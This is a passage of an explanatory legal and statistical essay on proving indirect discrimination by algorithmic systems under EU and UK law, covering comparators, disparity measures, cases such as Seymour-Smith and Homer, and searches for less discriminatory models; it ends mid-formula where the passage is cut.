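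Wachter and colleagues think the EU court's approach misses a common pattern. Suppose a lender puts 1,000 customers through extra checks, 50 from each of twenty ethnic groups. The checks don't single out any one group, but if almost all the customers who avoid them are ethnically Danish, the practice plainly favours that group over everyone else. This is visible only from the composition of the favoured group. A similar pattern could arise with a model that uses birthplace or an accent score. Under *Jyske Finans*, an auditor who wants the finding to be useful in court should try to name an ethnic group and measure how the feature affects it, instead of reporting a gap between "foreign" and "native".

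In *Parris*, the Court of Justice refused to combine age with sexual orientation. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, had lived with his male partner for some thirty years. His pension scheme paid a survivor's pension to a spouse or civil partner only if the couple had married or registered before the member turned 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already over 60. An older heterosexual colleague or a younger gay one could have met the condition, but nobody who was both gay and born before 1951 could.

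In *Parris*, the Court of Justice considered sexual orientation and age separately. It found no discrimination based on sexual orientation, because the pension scheme treated spouses and civil partners alike and EU law did not oblige Ireland to recognise same-sex partnerships sooner. It found no age discrimination, because the employment directive lets pension schemes set age conditions. An auditor who reports results for older gay men is measuring a real pattern, but under *Parris* a claimant cannot rely on the combination of age and sexual orientation as a separate ground of discrimination. The 2023 pay directive recognises discrimination based on sex combined with another ground, but only for pay.

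### Conditional demographic disparity

The baseline statistic that Wachter and colleagues propose, conditional demographic disparity, makes the choice of comparator explicit. The analyst picks some attributes R, such as the role a person applied for, and looks only at people who share them. Wachter and colleagues then define two shares:

A_R = accepted protected applicants with attributes R / all accepted applicants with attributes R

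D_R = rejected protected applicants with attributes R / all rejected applicants with attributes R

There is a disparity if D_R > A_R. They want courts to see the size of the two shares and deliberately set no threshold.

"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" presents its statistic as matching the Court of Justice's "gold standard", but that label is the paper's own. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court said the "best approach" was to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot meet a requirement with the same proportions for women. The Court's percentages are shares of each sex, while A and D are a group's shares of the accepted and the rejected applicants. The two calculations always agree on which group is worse off, but they can give very different impressions of the size of the disadvantage. Suppose 52% of 10,000 majority applicants and 28% of 100 minority applicants succeed. The minority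 makes up 0.5% of acceptances and 1.5% of rejections. That gap of one percentage point looks trivial, although a minority applicant is little more than half as likely to succeed as a majority applicant. A report on a small group should give both sets of percentages.

An example shows what conditioning does. An employer fills two roles. Role X attracts 800 men and 200 women, and the employer accepts 60% of each group. Role Y attracts 200 men and 800 women, and the employer accepts 20% of each group.

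| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's share of acceptances (A) | Women's share of rejections (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role X | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20% | 20% |
| Role Y | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80% | 80% |
| Both roles | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 35% | 60% |

The disparity is large across both roles combined but absent within each role. When a pattern disappears or reverses within subgroups, statisticians call it Simpson's paradox. The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. In the published data for six departments, women made up 32% of the people admitted and 46% of those rejected. When Wachter and colleagues condition on department, weighting each by its number of applicants, women make up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight advantage for women. The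 figures change because, as their table shows, about half the men but only 7% of the women had applied to the two departments that admitted most of their applicants.

### When sorting is the practice

The overall gap in the two-role example is the product of two differences. Of the men, 80% are in the pool for role X, against 20% of the women. Role X accepts 60% of its applicants and role Y accepts 20%. So:

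(0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.24

The 24-point gap between 52% and 28% would disappear if men and women were spread evenly across the roles, or if both roles accepted the same share of people. Conditioning on role ignores both differences. Whether that is right depends on what the claimant is contesting.

The same numbers in the table can call for different comparison pools, depending on which decision is contested. Suppose applicants chose a role from a public list, and a woman contests the employer's test for role X. Only applicants for X took the test, so they are the pool, and she has no disparity to show. Now suppose people apply to the company and a model assigns them to roles. If she contests the assignment, the pool is all 2,000 applicants, and the model has assigned men to the role with better odds four times as often as it assigned women. Conditioning on role would remove the disparity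 she is contesting from the figures.

A claimant might also contest the difference between the roles. The Court of Appeal describes an earlier EU case, *Enderby*, in which the British health service paid a mostly female profession less than a mostly male one for work of equal value. Comparing men and women within each profession would not have shown this difference. The EU court held that the difference was enough to require an explanation from the employer.

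British judges have also rejected a comparison that controlled for too much. In the Muslim prison chaplain's challenge to the length-of-service pay scale, an appeal tribunal compared only chaplains recruited since 2002, when salaried posts opened to Muslims, and found no disadvantage. The UK Supreme Court held that the comparison had to include everyone the pay scale affected. Muslim chaplains earned less because they had started later, so holding the start date constant hid the disadvantage.

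An analyst therefore has to know which practice is being challenged before choosing R, and the data do not contain that information. Wachter and colleagues accept this and leave courts to decide which factors are reasonable to condition on. This is still difficult in practice for a company that audits itself before any complaint, because no claimant has identified a practice. The company can report the figures with and without conditioning and say who or what did the sorting. Trying every combination of attributes is a poor substitute, because some will show a disparity by chance.

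Conditioning on one attribute also leaves other differences in place. Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, trained a model to predict high incomes from US census records while equalising its predictions for men and women within each occupation. It predicted a high income for 28% of men and 24% of women. Among people in the top 5% for capital gains, it did so for 90% of men and 86% of women, compared with 24% and 22% for everyone else. Rich people tend to have high incomes, so much of this gap probably reflects accurate prediction. Whether the gap matters legally depends on the country. In 2019, ten EU member states had laws that protected something close to socio-economic status.

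### A comparator for one person

*Situation testing* is an older way for a rejected applicant to find out whether she herself has a case, which she cannot learn from group shares. In its legal form, investigators send matched people, such as a Black couple and a white couple, to the same nightclub or landlord and compare what happens. Computer scientists adapted it for records of past decisions. For each woman who complains, software finds the most similar women and the most similar men in the data and compares how often the decision-maker refused each group.

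Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, change the way the software picks the men. If being a woman has lowered her salary, they argue, men with the same salary are not really in her position. Their method works as follows:

1. Experts draw up a causal model of how sex affects the other facts in the file, such as salary and bank balance.
2. The software uses the model to estimate what the complainant's file would contain if she were a man.
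3. It finds the k women most similar to her actual file and the k men most similar to the imagined one.
4. It subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's. A positive difference is potential discrimination.
5. It calculates a margin of error for the difference.

For instance, if a bank refused 9 of 15 women and 2 of 15 men, the refusal rates would differ by 47 percentage points. The one-sided 95% margin of error is about 25 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

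A test of counterfactual situation testing used 5,000 invented loan applications, 1,712 of them from women, in which being a woman lowered both salary and savings. The bank's rule used only those two figures. With 15 people in each comparison group, ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women, and the counterfactual version flagged 288, including all 55.

The averages explain the difference. Women similar to those whom only the counterfactual method flagged had an average salary of about $86,300 and an average balance of $24,700. Ordinary matching found men with almost the same finances, and the bank refused 99% of them. The counterfactual method found men with an average salary of about $96,900 and an average balance of $28,700, and the bank refused 5% of them.

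Because the bank's rule ignored sex, two people with identical finances always got the same answer. The 55 cases found by ordinary matching seem to involve women just below the cut-off whose closest male matches were slightly richer and just above it. The other cases come from the income gap that the researchers built into the data. Those cases are closer to indirect discrimination, but a bank would try to justify them by its obvious interest in whether borrowers can repay. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore describe their result as evidence for a prima facie case.

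The experiment was also easy because the researchers knew the correct causal model, having used it to create the data. Nobody knows the correct model for real applicants, and the researchers describe the model as an agreed view of the problem that need not be the only or the correct one. The margin of error does not cover this uncertainty. It can also understate the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. If the bank refused all of the women and none of the men, the formula would give a margin of zero, even with 15 people on each side.

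Some legal scholars and philosophers object to changing a protected characteristic while holding everything else fixed. Alvarez and Ruggieri take this objection mainly from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. The argument is that race and sex are social categories, and belonging to one partly means having had certain schools, jobs, neighbourhoods and treatment by other people. A Black applicant with all of that held constant and only the race changed is not a white applicant in any ordinary sense. An auditor who swaps the name on a CV and reruns a model can learn whether the model reacts to that signal of race, but not what the applicant would have experienced as a white person.

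Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that their method meets the objection because the imagined man's salary and savings change too. This answers the part of the objection about effects, but not the claim that sex is not a separate cause at all, since a causal model still treats sex as something that can be changed separately and then affects other facts. Someone also has to decide which facts change with sex. If salary changes but occupation does not, the imagined man has the same occupation as the woman but earns more. If occupation changes as well, he may be an engineer when she is a nurse. Two reasonable experts could create different men for the same woman and disagree about whether she has a case.

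The objection is much weaker against an ordinary claim of indirect discrimination. The Greek judges compared how many actual women and men were shorter than 1.70 m. They did not have to imagine Maria-Eleni Kalliri as a man or guess how tall he would have been.

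## How large a disadvantage must be

Once a court has decided whom to compare, the claimant must show that the contested practice puts her group at a "particular disadvantage". The EU directives and the UK's Equality Act use this phrase but set no numerical threshold, and courts generally have not set one either. Wachter and colleagues divide particular disadvantage into the nature of the harm, its severity for each person, and the number of people in the group who suffer it compared with others in a similar situation. The number of people affected tends to matter more than severity, so a minor harm to many people can be enough.

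The disadvantage in *Kalliri* was clearly large enough, because the Greek height rule excluded far more women than men. Courts have more trouble deciding when the gap is modest.

### Two years' service

Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez each lost their jobs in May 1991 after fifteen months. Neither could claim compensation for unfair dismissal, because since 1985 British law had required two years with the same employer. They argued that this requirement indirectly discriminated against women. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it.

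In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment* (1999), usually called *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice heard three proposals for how big a gap should be:

- The two women argued that any difference that was more than minimal should require a justification, if reliable figures covered the whole workforce and a long period.
- The UK government wanted a markedly different impact.
- The European Commission proposed statistical significance.

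The Court asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet the requirement, and thought the 1985 figures did not appear to show this. But it said a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it was "persistent and relatively constant" over a long period. It left national judges to decide what to conclude from such a gap.

The case returned to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The gap had stayed between 7.8 and 8.8 percentage points from 1985 to 1990, narrowed to 7.1 in 1991, and fallen to 4.3 by 1993. Both sides accepted these figures. In *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000), the judges split three to two over whether the gap was considerable.

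Lord Slynn, in the minority, reasoned that the Court of Justice had not thought the 1985 gap large enough. Women had gained slightly on men by 1991, so he thought it would be odd to find discrimination then and not in 1985. Lord Nicholls, whose reasoning the majority adopted, placed the figures in "borderline country". He was unwilling to dismiss the gap as inconsiderable when it had persisted for seven years across the country's entire workforce. The lower courts had also disagreed, with the Divisional Court finding the gap too small and the Court of Appeal finding it large enough.

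The two women still lost, because the majority also held that the government had justified the rule.

### Pass rates and failure rates

Women met the two-year requirement 0.89 times as often as men and failed it 1.38 times as often. Both ratios describe the same gap of 8.5 percentage points, but they can rank practices differently, as this comparison shows. Its last row is an invented fraud check that flags 8% of one group and 2% of another.

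| Practice | Pass rates | Gap (points) | Ratio of pass rates | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year rule, 1985 | 68.9% and 77.4% | 8.5 | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| Hiring model from the earlier example | 38% and 50% | 12 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| Greek height rule | 19% and 80% | 61 | 0.24 | 4.05 |
| Fraud check | 92% and 98% | 6 | 0.94 | 4.00 |

The two-year rule is milder than the hiring model by pass rates but harsher by failure rates. The fraud check looks almost harmless in one column and nearly as bad as the height rule in the other. When most people pass, the ratio of pass rates stays close to 1 even if one group fails several times as often. The ratio of failure rates likewise stays close to 1 when hardly anyone passes.

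The Court of Justice recommended comparing both pass rates and failure rates, but then discussed only pass rates. Lord Nicholls left open whether failure rates should count. One Divisional Court judge examined them and still thought the disparity less than considerable, so the choice of ratio does not determine the outcome either.

### Gaps that reflect older inequality

Judges may also ask whether a gap makes an existing inequality worse. In *YS v NK*, an Austrian man had retired with a large occupational pension from a company that the province of Lower Austria controlled. New laws withheld part of such pensions above a threshold and froze them for 2018 if the recipient's total pension income exceeded €4,980 a month. He complained that the laws affected more men than women.

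In the *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 7 May 2020*, Juliane Kokott advised the Court of Justice that any greater effect on men would almost certainly come from their higher average pay and larger share of management jobs. The laws therefore did not widen the economic gap between the sexes, so she thought they needed less justification.

Weerts and colleagues take this to mean more broadly that particular disadvantage is meant to catch practices that reinforce structural inequality, and not every imbalance. That reading goes further than the case does. Kokott made her point when discussing justification, and the Court did not repeat it in its sex discrimination reasoning in *YS v NK* (2020). The Court told the Austrian court to compare the proportions of men and women affected, among everyone the laws covered, and to ask whether the proportion was considerably higher for men.

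Still, an evaluator can't answer Kokott's question with a group fairness metric. A 12-point gap in selection rates gets the same score whether it favours the richer group or the poorer one. Answering her question requires facts about pay, wealth or past exclusion, which the system's outputs do not contain.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies set a numerical threshold, the four-fifths rule, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An evaluator divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The agencies generally regard a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact.

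The agencies meant this as a rule of thumb to help them focus on serious discrepancies. A smaller difference could still count if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if it rested on small numbers. An employer whose ratio fell below 0.8 could still defend the practice as a business necessity.

Software tends to omit these qualifications. IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360, for instance, includes a metric called "disparate impact" that is the ratio of two selection rates. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen argued in 2022 that researchers had treated one part of American disparate impact law as the whole and built it into popular toolkits. A developer who sees "disparate impact: 0.85" can easily mistake it for legal clearance, which the agencies never offered.

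Using the four-fifths threshold in Europe is also a mistake. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) argue in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that the dominance of American examples has spread misconceptions about what is lawful elsewhere, and that the threshold for proving liability is lower in the UK. *Seymour-Smith* supports their view. The two-year rule would have passed the four-fifths test comfortably in 1985 and in every later year on record, yet three of the five Lords found its effect on women considerable.

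### How many people the figures cover

The four-fifths ratio does not account for sample size. Suppose the hiring model has assessed 50 people from each group and selected 25 from one and 19 from the other. The ratio is 0.76, the same as if it had selected 500 and 380 out of 1,000 each. But in the smaller sample, selecting one more person from the second group would have raised the ratio to 0.80, which meets the rule.

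A z-score measures how large a gap is compared with the variation that chance alone would produce. With n people in each group and an overall selection rate of 44%, it is:

z = (0.50 − 0.38) / √(0.44 × 0.56 × 2/n)

With 50 people per group, z is about 1.2. If the model selected from both groups at the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 23% of the time. With 1,000 per group, z is about 5.4, and that probability falls to less than one in ten million. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant when z exceeds 1.96, and American courts have often looked for a difference of two or three standard deviations, which is a z of 2 or 3.

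Statistical significance helps to rule out chance, but it does not measure whether a gap is big enough to matter. This is a weakness in the test that the Commission proposed in *Seymour-Smith*. With complete records on the British workforce in that case, about 18.7 million people, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point would be highly significant. The Court of Justice instead told national judges to check whether the figures cover enough people and whether they reflect a purely fortuitous or short-term pattern, and to consider separately whether the gap is considerable.

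The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that no gap exists. With 50 people per group, the margin of error is so wide that the true gap could be zero or 30 points. A claimant would struggle to rely on this result alone, and a company that has to disprove discrimination can't rely on it either.

Sargeant and Magnusson add that a model's predictions are themselves estimates. Noisy labels, limited data and a badly specified model can make them less accurate, and a larger audit sample does not fix these problems.

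### Proof without statistics

A claimant may be unable to get figures like these, especially from a company that keeps its model secret. But the Court confirmed in *YS v NK* that national law may allow claimants to establish indirect discrimination by any means. Kokott pointed out that lack of access to the statistics must not defeat the purpose of the directive, and that a court may use other available data if it finds them representative.

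A lack of transparency can even help the claimant. The Danish company Danfoss added individual supplements to basic wages, and its employees could not tell how it calculated them. In 1989 the Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women in a relatively large group of employees earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The average pay gap in that case was about 7%. Weerts and colleagues draw on *Danfoss* to argue that a lack of transparency about an algorithm can help shift the burden of proof. A lack of transparency alone would probably not be enough, since the Danish employees also had pay figures.

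### The exam-proctoring complaint

A Dutch case shows how far a discrimination claim can get without error rates for the software itself. Robin Pocornie was a master's student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam in 2020–21, when the pandemic had moved most exams online. The university used Proctorio, a program that checks for a student's face through the webcam. It sometimes failed to detect hers and displayed messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". Pocornie, who is Black, suspected that her skin colour was the reason. The university rejected her complaint, so she took it to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The Institute's decisions are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages, according to Cursor's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*.

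In December 2022 the Institute issued an interim decision in Pocornie's favour. It relied on the undisputed fact that she had had trouble logging in, and on research that had found that face recognition software generally works less well on people with darker skin. Weerts and colleagues explain that this evidence amounted to a prima facie case of indirect race discrimination.

The university thought an unstable internet connection was a more likely explanation. It pointed out that other students had also had login problems and that no other students of colour had made similar complaints. It also cited an external investigation that the supplier said had found nothing wrong. DUB's *Proctorio was widely used during Covid* reports that the Institute did not think these arguments outweighed the evidence, and noted that the investigation was not public. The university then had ten weeks to prove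 that the software had not discriminated, according to PrivacyWeb's *Eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd*.

In October 2023 the Institute decided, based on login data, that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. Her delays could have come from her internet connection or her glasses. According to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023), the Institute did not rule out that the software could discriminate in other situations. It also did not blame the university for failing to test the program beforehand, since the university had relied on Proctorio's information under the pressure of the pandemic.

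Pocornie won on a different point. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the university waited seven months to deal with her complaint, and that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedures.

Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights tech november 2023* (2023) objects that one of the university's own professors wrote the statistical report, and that the Institute considered only Pocornie's case instead of examining how the software worked in general. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, was not neutral, because it had criticised the report at the request of the group that advised her. But it is right to distinguish her case from the software's general performance. Data on one student's logins can help explain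 what happened to her, but they can't establish whether the program fails more often for dark-skinned students as a group. A controlled test could have measured that by using faces with a range of skin tones, with and without glasses, under the same lighting.

### What an evaluator can settle beforehand

An evaluator can choose the sample size before seeing any results. If the selection rates are 50% and 38%, a test needs about 270 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If they are 50% and 45%, it needs about 1,560 per group. An evaluator who can recruit only 100 people per group should state from the start that the test will probably miss gaps of either size.

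The report's format can also be fixed to include raw counts, the gap with its confidence interval, and the ratios of both pass rates and failure rates. Publishing both ratios stops a company from picking whichever looks better. Because the persistence of the disparity affected the outcome in *Seymour-Smith*, evaluators should repeat the same measurements at regular intervals and keep the old results. Lord Nicholls similarly held that a government must monitor a measure that turns out to have a disparate impact, and that the greater the disparity, the more diligently it must do so.

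An evaluator cannot learn from this how large a gap the law allows. The Lords had agreed figures covering the whole workforce for nine years, and they still disagreed about the word "considerable". A company may be wise to investigate every gap above 5 points, but that threshold is a choice about how to use its own time. A 4-point gap may still be a particular disadvantage if it lasts for years or keeps an already poor group out of housing.

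## Justification, proportionality and less discriminatory alternatives

A defendant who cannot dispute that a practice caused the disadvantage can still defend it by proving that it is objectively justified. The Court of Justice set out the test for employers in *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986). Bilka, a West German department store chain, excluded most part-time staff from its pension scheme, which affected far more women than men. The company wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers generally refused to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court held that Bilka could justify the exclusion if it met a "real need" and was appropriate and necessary for meeting that need. It left the German courts to decide whether the exclusion passed this test.

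In *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), the UK Supreme Court explained how the parts of the test differ. Homer, a retired detective inspector, had worked since 1995 as a legal adviser for a database that police forces use. In 2005 his employer introduced a new grading structure whose top grade required a law degree. Homer met every other condition for that grade. He was 62 when the employer turned him down in 2006, and a part-time degree would have taken at least four years, so he could not have finished one before the normal retirement age of 65.

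The Supreme Court held that the requirement put people aged 60 to 65 at a particular disadvantage. It sent the question of justification back to the employment tribunal, which had treated "appropriate", "necessary" and "proportionate" as interchangeable. Lady Hale's lead judgment explained why the three terms have different meanings.

### Legitimate aim

Nobody disputed that recruiting and retaining good staff was a legitimate aim for Homer's employer. Lady Hale nevertheless distinguished between recruiting new advisers, retaining recent recruits and retaining long-serving staff. The prospect of a top grade might attract a young graduate, but denying Homer that grade was unlikely to encourage him to stay.

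The closest thing to a stated aim in a predictive model is its target, the outcome developers train it to predict. An evaluator can compare the target with the aim the company gives and report any mismatch, such as when a company says it wants skilled employees but trained its model to predict who stays for a year. If the company uses one model for both hiring and promotion, it needs evidence for each use. A court still has to decide whether low staff turnover is a real business need and whether it is important enough to pursue this way.

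### Suitability

A measure is appropriate if it helps to achieve the aim. Lady Hale gave the example of pay scales that rise with age regardless of experience, which cannot achieve the aim of rewarding experience. In Homer's case, the tribunal had to consider whether requiring existing staff to have a degree helped to recruit or retain anyone.

Evaluations provide their best evidence at this step. A validation study can show whether a model's scores predict the outcome better than chance for the job and applicants in question. An evaluator can also remove a contested feature, retrain the model and measure the difference. If accuracy is 82.0% with postcodes and 81.9% without them, the company will struggle to explain what postcodes contribute. However, other features may carry the same information, so the retrained model may still sort people by neighbourhood. The evaluator should therefore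 measure the change in disparity as well as in accuracy.

### Necessity

A measure can serve its aim and still go further than reasonably necessary. Lady Hale suggested that the tribunal consider a "grandfather clause", which would exempt people appointed before the degree requirement existed. Against this option, she noted that such clauses usually preserve benefits staff already have, whereas Homer wanted to enter a new grade.

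An alternative must not create new discrimination. Lord Mance worried that exempting only staff close to retirement would be unfair to younger colleagues whose experience made a degree just as unnecessary. Lady Hale illustrated a better kind of remedy with an earlier case about London Underground train drivers. New rosters disadvantaged women because more women were single parents, and the employer could have accommodated single parents of either sex.

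Repairing a model by lowering the cut-off score for women alone treats men less favourably because of their sex, which risks direct discrimination. Replacing a feature or changing the cut-off for everyone avoids that problem. An evaluator can measure how well each proposed alternative works and how much disparity it leaves, but cannot prove that no better one exists.

### Balance

The final step compares the importance of the aim with the harm to the group. Homer's employer had denied him the benefits of the top grade, the most important of which was probably a larger pension, but had not dismissed or demoted him. Lady Hale found that neither the employment tribunal nor the first appeal tribunal had made this comparison.

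British tribunals must weigh for themselves whether a criterion is justified. Lady Hale cited an earlier ruling that it is not enough for a reasonable employer to think so. An auditor's opinion that a trade-off is reasonable therefore cannot settle the question either, but the auditor can count the people who lose out and describe what they lose, such as an interview, a loan or a home. Brightmine reports that after the Supreme Court sent Homer's case back, the employment tribunal decided that his employer's actions were not justified.

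Courts apply these steps more or less strictly depending on the area of law. In a 2015 case about barristers, the UK Supreme Court explained that proportionality differs between EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights, and also within EU law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court on EU and ECHR proportionality* (2015).

### Accuracy as a defence

A company may argue that its model is justified because it predicts well. This argument has some force in lending, because lenders need to know who is likely to repay and borrowers suffer when they take on debt they cannot afford. If two groups differ in their true risk, an accurate model will give them different average scores. Sargeant and Magnusson warn that forcing the averages to match in such a case could harm the protected group.

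Accuracy is mostly evidence of suitability. It does not show that the model is necessary, because another model may predict equally well with less disparity. It also does not show that the benefit outweighs the harm. An accuracy figure itself depends on the labels that the evaluator treats as correct.

In the 1980s, a British medical school selected students with a program trained on its past admission files. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, recounts that the staff who made those admission decisions had been biased against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, and that the program reproduced their bias. An evaluator who scored the program against the staff's decisions would have rewarded it for copying them.

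Biased labels can make the worse model look better. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants from one group would do a job well, but past managers underrated a quarter of such people, so the records label only 300 of the 400 as good.

- One model selects exactly the 300 people with good labels. Its accuracy against the records is 100%, but it misses 100 people who would do the job well.
- Another model selects all 400 good applicants. Against the records it makes 100 mistakes, so its accuracy is 90%.

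Here the evaluation marks the better model down for correct predictions. Sargeant and Magnusson formalise the problem by measuring, for each person, the distance between the probability of the recorded outcome and the probability of the outcome the company cares about. If the average distance differs between groups that are alike in legitimate respects, the recorded outcome may be an inappropriate target. Their measure gives the size of the distance but not its direction, so an evaluator would also need to check whether the records underrate or overrate the group.

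A company can fairly object that anyone can allege bad labels. The evaluator can strengthen the allegation by testing it. Assessors could re-rate a sample of employees' work without knowing the employees' sex, or the evaluator could replace managers' ratings with sales or error counts. If a model trained on the new labels produces much less disparity, the old model's accuracy is a weak defence.

A prediction can also be correct only because of conditions the company could change. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a shop that requires a minimum height because staff have to reach high shelves. A model that used height to predict who could restock those shelves might be very accurate, but height would matter much less if the shop bought a step stool. The model's accuracy under the old conditions does not show that the shop needs taller staff, because changing the conditions is an alternative.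 Accuracy can also decline without any decision by the company, for example if a bank trains its model on old data or on customers in another country.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can often build several models that predict about equally well but treat different people favourably. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this model multiplicity. For instance, two models may each misjudge 18% of applicants, but not the same ones. If one causes less disparity, a company can choose it to reduce the disadvantage without losing accuracy.

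Emily Black and colleagues and, separately, Gillis and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies should look for such models before using one for important decisions. A basic search has four steps:

1. Train many models, varying the features, the settings, the random starting point and, where there is reason to doubt it, the target.
2. Measure the accuracy and disparity of each on people whose records played no part in training.
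3. Discard every model that another model beats on one measure and at least equals on the other.
4. Test the chosen model again on a fresh sample.

The models left after the third step form the Pareto frontier, where a developer cannot improve one measure without making the other worse.

The fourth step matters because the best result out of many is partly luck. The hiring model from earlier had a selection ratio of 0.76 in a sample of 1,000 people per group, with a standard error of about 0.04. If a developer tested 100 models that all had a true ratio of 0.76, each on a separate sample of that size, the best would probably score about 0.86, and a company that reported that figure would be claiming an improvement that did not exist.

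A company might also object that the search might never end, because one more attempt could always find a better model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) answers this by treating the search as an optimal stopping problem, in which the company keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity is large enough.

Suppose each new model is equally accurate and its selection ratio is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.70 and 0.90. If the best ratio so far is b, the next model has a (0.90 − b)/0.20 chance of beating it, and would beat it by (0.90 − b)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives:

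expected improvement = (0.90 − b)² / 0.40

The expected improvement is 0.10 when the best ratio is 0.70, 0.025 when it is 0.80, and only 0.001 when it is 0.88. A company that made another attempt only if it expected to gain at least 0.01 would stop once its best ratio reached about 0.84. In practice the company doesn't know the range and has to estimate it from the models it has already trained.

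This lets the company show a court how many models it trained, how quickly the improvements shrank and when it stopped. But someone has to choose the 0.01, and a court may think that a large company deciding on thousands of jobs should have continued for a smaller gain. Benjamin Laufer and colleagues argued in 2025 that a definition of a less discriminatory algorithm cannot be purely quantitative and has to include a standard of reasonableness.

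Finding a less discriminatory alternative is harder for American plaintiffs, who must produce one themselves. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that the simplest ways to find one require the trained model or much of its training data. The employer usually controls both. In Europe, the company must prove necessity and is also able to run the search.

### Three models

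Suppose a search leaves a company with three models. The figures below are for a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, 2,000 of them from a protected group, with a selection rate of 40% for everyone else.

| Accuracy | Selection ratio | Wrong predictions | Selected from the protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.70 | 1,800 | 560 |
| 81.5% | 0.85 | 1,850 | 680 |
| 78% | 0.95 | 2,200 | 760 |

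The 82% accurate model is hard to defend as necessary when the 81.5% accurate model is available. Switching to the less accurate model results in 50 more wrong predictions and 120 more people selected from the protected group. The difference in accuracy may also be due to chance. If the two models give different answers for 10% of the 10,000 applicants, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, which is larger than the half-point gap.

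The company might still be able to justify using the 82% model. If the job is driving a school bus, and most of the 50 extra mistakes involve hiring unsafe drivers whom that model would have rejected, half a point of accuracy might matter a great deal. An evaluator should report which kinds of mistake each model makes, because overall accuracy gives the same weight to rejecting a suitable applicant and hiring a dangerous one.

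The definition of a less discriminatory alternative also affects the result. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes such alternatives as models with equal overall performance and less disparate impact. A strict reading would exclude the 81.5% model because of a difference that the test might not be able to detect. The looser American wording, that an alternative must serve the same goal, and the European requirement of reasonable necessity both leave room to argue that half a point is immaterial.

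Choosing between the 81.5% and 78% models is harder. The 78% model selects 80 more people from the protected group but makes 350 more mistakes, which is more than four for each additional person selected. All three models are on the Pareto frontier, so it can't be used to choose between them.

If the company is deciding whom to invite to a half-hour interview, most of those mistakes do little harm, and a court might expect it to accept them. If the company is deciding who can afford a large loan, many of the mistakes could leave people in debt, including people from the protected group. The balance also depends on what rejected applicants lose and whether they can easily apply elsewhere. An evaluator can present these facts to a court, but they do not determine how many mistakes the company should accept to give one more person from the protected group a chance.

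The 81.5% model improves on the 82% model but could still be unlawful. Its ratio of 0.85 may reflect a particular disadvantage, and an alternative outside the table may be better than any of the three models in it.

### Alternatives without a model

Sargeant and Magnusson caution that looking for a less discriminatory algorithm should not replace looking for a less discriminatory alternative, and the alternative may be to use no algorithm at all. A developer could have trained thousands of models on Homer's workplace records without discovering a grandfather clause. A search over different uses of height would not have produced the physical test that the EU court suggested in *Kalliri*.

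However, an organisation that abandons a model still has to make decisions, and people can discriminate too. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that it matters whether one compares an algorithm with real human decisions or with an ideal world free of discrimination. If recruiters selected women at 0.60 times the rate of men before a company adopted a model with a ratio of 0.85, going back to the recruiters would probably leave women worse off.

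An evaluator should therefore test the proposed replacement in the same way as the model. For a hiring tool, this could mean sending one random sample of applications to trained recruiters and another to the model, then comparing selection rates, later job performance and cost. A structured interview or a work sample might do better than either. If the company never tried any of these alternatives, an evaluator cannot say how well they would have worked, and the company has less evidence that its model is necessary.

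### Estimated and true differences

Sargeant and Magnusson propose a condition, *conditional estimation parity*, that separates real differences between groups from differences that a model introduces by mistake. It begins with the error in a prediction:

ε = p̂ − p

For a loan applicant, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability of default, and p is the true probability. The true probability need not be 0 or 1, because even complete information about an applicant may leave some uncertainty about whether they will default. Sargeant and Magnusson regard this remaining uncertainty as a genuine risk, but hold the developer responsible for errors in estimation and modelling.

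Let G be the applicant's group and X the facts that a lender may legitimately consider, such as income and debts. E means the average, and the vertical bar again means "among people for whom". Conditional estimation parity requires:

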